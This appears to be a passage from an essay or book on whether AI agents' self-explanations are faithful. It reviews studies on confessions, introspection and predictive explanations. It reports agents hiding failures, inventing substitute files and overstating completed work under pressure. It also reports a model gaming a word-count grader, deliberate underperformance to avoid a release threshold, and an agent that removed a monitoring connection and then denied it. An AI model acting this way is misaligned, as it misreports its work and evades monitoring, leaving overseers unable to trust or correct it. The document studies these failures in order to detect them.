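MYCIN explained its conduct by looking up answers in a record of the rules it had run. A language model generates a self-report as it generates any other text, and nothing ensures that the report matches the record of what the model did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how language models work internally, nevertheless treats such reports as a continuation of MYCIN's explanations.

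Suppose the traveller asks the travel program why it chose the £285 flight. The reply could fail in three ways:

- **Lack of access.** The program replies that the departure time decided the choice. The partner rule decided it, but the program has no usable information about that when it writes the reply.
- **Omission.** The program replies that the flight is refundable and lands at noon. It leaves out the £240 fare in its own search results.
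- **Contradiction.** The program replies that it found no cheaper refundable flight, although the trace shows one.

A designer can catch an omission or a contradiction by comparing the agent's reply with the trace. An agent's lack of access to the causes of its own actions is harder to catch, because the trace may fit the wrong reason as well as the right one. It also needs a different remedy, since even an honest agent cannot report a cause it has no information about.

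### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of missing access. The researchers had Claude add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps and traced the computation inside the network. The full study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model.

Researchers found two parallel paths in the model's addition. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. For example, if the estimate was 88 to 97 and the numbers being added ended in 6 and 9, the sum had to end in 5, and 95 is the only number in that range that does.

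When asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

The difference between the model's explanation and its traced computation doesn't affect a user who wanted the sum, but it might mislead a designer. If the model began to answer 85, a designer who relied on its explanation would look for a forgotten carry, which is how a child gets 85. The traced computation suggests looking instead for a fault in the estimate of size.

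The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the method itself. The study is good evidence that the two paths exist, but it cannot rule out something like a carry elsewhere in the network. It is also not evidence that the model lied, because nothing suggests that the model had a more accurate account available and withheld it.

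### Failures that the agent leaves out

In other cases, the agent plainly has the information. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents 200 office-style tasks they could not complete as instructed, because a tool was broken or a file was missing or irrelevant. The users' instructions never encouraged lying.

The researchers judged success twice, once from the agent's final report and once from its trace, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. They counted the agent as deceptive if:

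*success according to the report > success according to the trace*

This is true only if the report scores 1 and the trace scores 0. The definition does not require any intention to deceive. In practice, another model, GPT-5, read each final response and checked whether it mentioned the problem. These are the results for 11 models from 2024 and 2025:

| The obstacle | What counted as deceptive | Average rate | Lowest and highest rates |
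|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's file-reading tools did not work | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1), 97.5% (Kimi-k2) |
| The file did not contain the information needed | Giving a definite answer anyway | 76.4% | 55% (Llama-3.1-405B), 90% (Kimi-k2) |
| The agent could not read the right file, but could read one with a similar name | Answering from the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama-3.1-405B), 90% (GLM-4.5) |
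| The agent had no tool for downloading a file | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 97.5% (two models) |

Most of these are omissions. Some agents went further and contradicted their own record by inventing a document, saving it under the requested name and treating it as the download. When the requested file did not exist, ten of the 11 models did this in 25% to 70% of tasks. GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file too, but its rate was 0% because it always labelled the file as synthetic. The label lets users decide whether a made-up example is useful to them.

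Lack of access does not explain these results. In one log, an agent recorded "Dose found: None" for a medicine and then gave the user a specific dose. Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards answers that look complete, and that agents may treat an error message as a minor glitch.

Many tasks required answers in a fixed format, such as a choice from several options, which left no obvious place to report a broken tool. Dropping this requirement cut the rate from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. A company that needs a fixed format could add a field for reporting problems. Telling agents not to guess and to report problems also helped, but Kimi-k2 still failed to do so in 50% of cases and GLM-4.5 in 30%.

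*DecepEval* (October 2026), a benchmark, found that agents deceived more under pressure to report success than under neutral instructions in all three of its task types. In one case, the agent's instructions included a warning that honestly reporting unmodified code would bring an immediate penalty. The agent understood the defect in the code but used limited test results to overstate how much of the work was complete.

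### A denial that the record contradicts

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had made a false statement about its own work. While moving a program, the agent removed a connection to a monitoring system so that the code would match a reference version. When a user asked whether it had removed the monitoring, it replied that it "did not remove an enabled monitor", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*.

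The record contradicts this reply and, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), also shows that the agent had considered whether to preserve the monitoring. The word "enabled" might mean that the agent thought the monitor was already off, but OpenAI classed the statement as false. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* quotes the company as saying it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.

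The user asked the right question and still got a false answer. Asking the agent more questions might have produced more denials, but comparing the code before and after the change would have settled the matter.

### Rewarding an honest second report

An agent may leave out failures because admitting them lowers its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that incentive. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had answered, the researchers asked it for a second text, called a *confession*, with three parts:

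1. a list of the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including unstated ones
2. an assessment of whether the answer met each one, with evidence
3. any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

A separate grader scored the confession only for honesty. This score never affected the reward for the main answer, so a model that had cheated could keep that reward and receive more for admitting it had cheated.

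The grader that scores confessions can make mistakes, so a model might learn to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, expect honest confessions to earn more reward than false ones. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests with a fake solution, so cheating earns more reward on average. If the model then denies cheating, the denial might also fool the confession grader 50% of the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and if the grader accepts true confessions more than 50% of the time, confessing earns more than denying.

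OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader caught fewer violations as training went on. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but they still became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its violations.

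Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. In 1,000 cases, 44 unconfessed violations would be about 9% of all violations if the model broke its instructions 500 times, but 44% if it did so 100 times.

Confessions address omission and contradiction but do little about lack of access. OpenAI found that almost all the misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised its mistake. A confession can also admit an act without giving the reason for it. In one test, the model read that scoring above 50% would prevent its release. It often confessed to submitting wrong answers, but did not explicitly say it had done so to stay under the limit.

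A confession is no substitute for the chain of thought. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor either the confession or the chain of thought and asked it to detect influences such as hints and biases. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession. They point out that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about without mentioning things it wasn't asked about. However, confessions worked even when the model had written no chain of thought.

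In its confession, the travel program would have to list the request for the cheapest refundable flight and report that the £285 booking did not meet it. The conflict with the partner rule would fit naturally in the third part. But OpenAI intends confessions for monitoring and diagnosis, so the travel company would still have to pass this on to the traveller.

### Training a model on what changes its answers

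Researchers can address lack of access by measuring what influences a model and training it to report the result. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this with small open-weight models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In one experiment, they planted hints such as "Hint: A" in multiple-choice questions, as in the earlier hint experiments. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what.

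Another experiment changed activations instead of text. The model had to complete "Paris is the capital of", but the researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from a sentence about Rome. The trained copy had to predict whether the answer would change, for example from France to Italy. An answer counted as correct only if both parts were right:

| Model predicting the behaviour of Qwen3-8B | Correct about removing a hint | Correct about replacing activations |
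|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model was poor at recognising when a hint would change an answer. It predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint changed about half the answers.

Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage over Llama partly to *privileged access*, meaning that a model can draw on information about its own workings that an outsider lacks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that the advantage follows from how the models are built, since a model's own activations are already in a form it can process, while another model has to learn to translate them. This objection does not cover the hint experiment, which used only text, but that result also has a simple alternative explanation. A copy of Qwen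 can find out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself.

Other evidence for privileged access is weak. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a study in which models were no better at estimating their own sampling temperature than that of other models. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a broader test using unexpected behaviour from real conversations. In one example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a programming function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. It had been misled by the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min"; when an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses.

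The researchers trained models to predict the effects of such edits on their own behaviour. They improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt that the training had not covered. But Qwen, when trained on data about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did, and the reverse was also true. If this holds for larger models, a company could train a separate model to explain its agent, which would avoid the risk of changing how the agent reasons.

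This training makes a model better at identifying what influences it, but gives it no incentive to report those influences to the user. Li and colleagues also warn that people may rely too heavily on a model's reports about itself, and call for more rigorous methods of checking them whenever the stakes are high.

### Whether a report helps people predict the agent

An explanation that names the real cause of a decision should help an observer predict what the agent will do when that cause changes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test:

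1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. An observer, here also a language model, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation. It predicts what the first model will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age.
3. The observer predicts again after reading the explanation.
4. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

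The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

*gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)*

If observers' predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 0.3. A gain of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, and a negative gain means it makes predictions worse.

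Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers predict its answers, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Gains also varied widely by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. Some of the shortfall from 100% is unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8%, compared with the model's actual score of 35.6%.

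Some explanations misled their readers. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers read the explanation and then wrongly predicted what the model would do. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although that principle implied it would drive straight on again.

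The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the other families it fell by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. Models therefore explained themselves slightly better than other models could, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could also supply.

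Karvonen and colleagues found a less encouraging result for behaviour in real conversations. They trained models to write open-ended explanations, which helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour that were often wrong. It is easier for a model to answer yes or no about an edit someone else proposes than to name the cause itself, which is what a user asks an agent to do.

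Most of these observers were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also includes human observers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive. A travel company should also test people, since travellers have to use the explanation. It could show them one booking and a new list of fares, and ask which flight the program would buy. A message that disclosed the partner rule should lead to more correct predictions than one that said "the best match".

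The choice of new cases determines what such a test can reveal. If the partner's flights all left around noon, a false report that the program prefers midday departures would improve predictions as much as a true report. To distinguish the two, the company would have to include partner flights at dawn and other airlines' flights at noon. With suitable cases, the test can reveal that an agent lacks access to its own decision process or has omitted a decisive cause.

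Knowing how an agent usually behaves is little help in detecting a false statement about a single past event. The user could not have used that knowledge to determine whether GPT-6 Astra had removed the monitor that day. Someone has to check the record, and METR's discovery of falsified tool calls is a reason to keep that record where the agent cannot change it.
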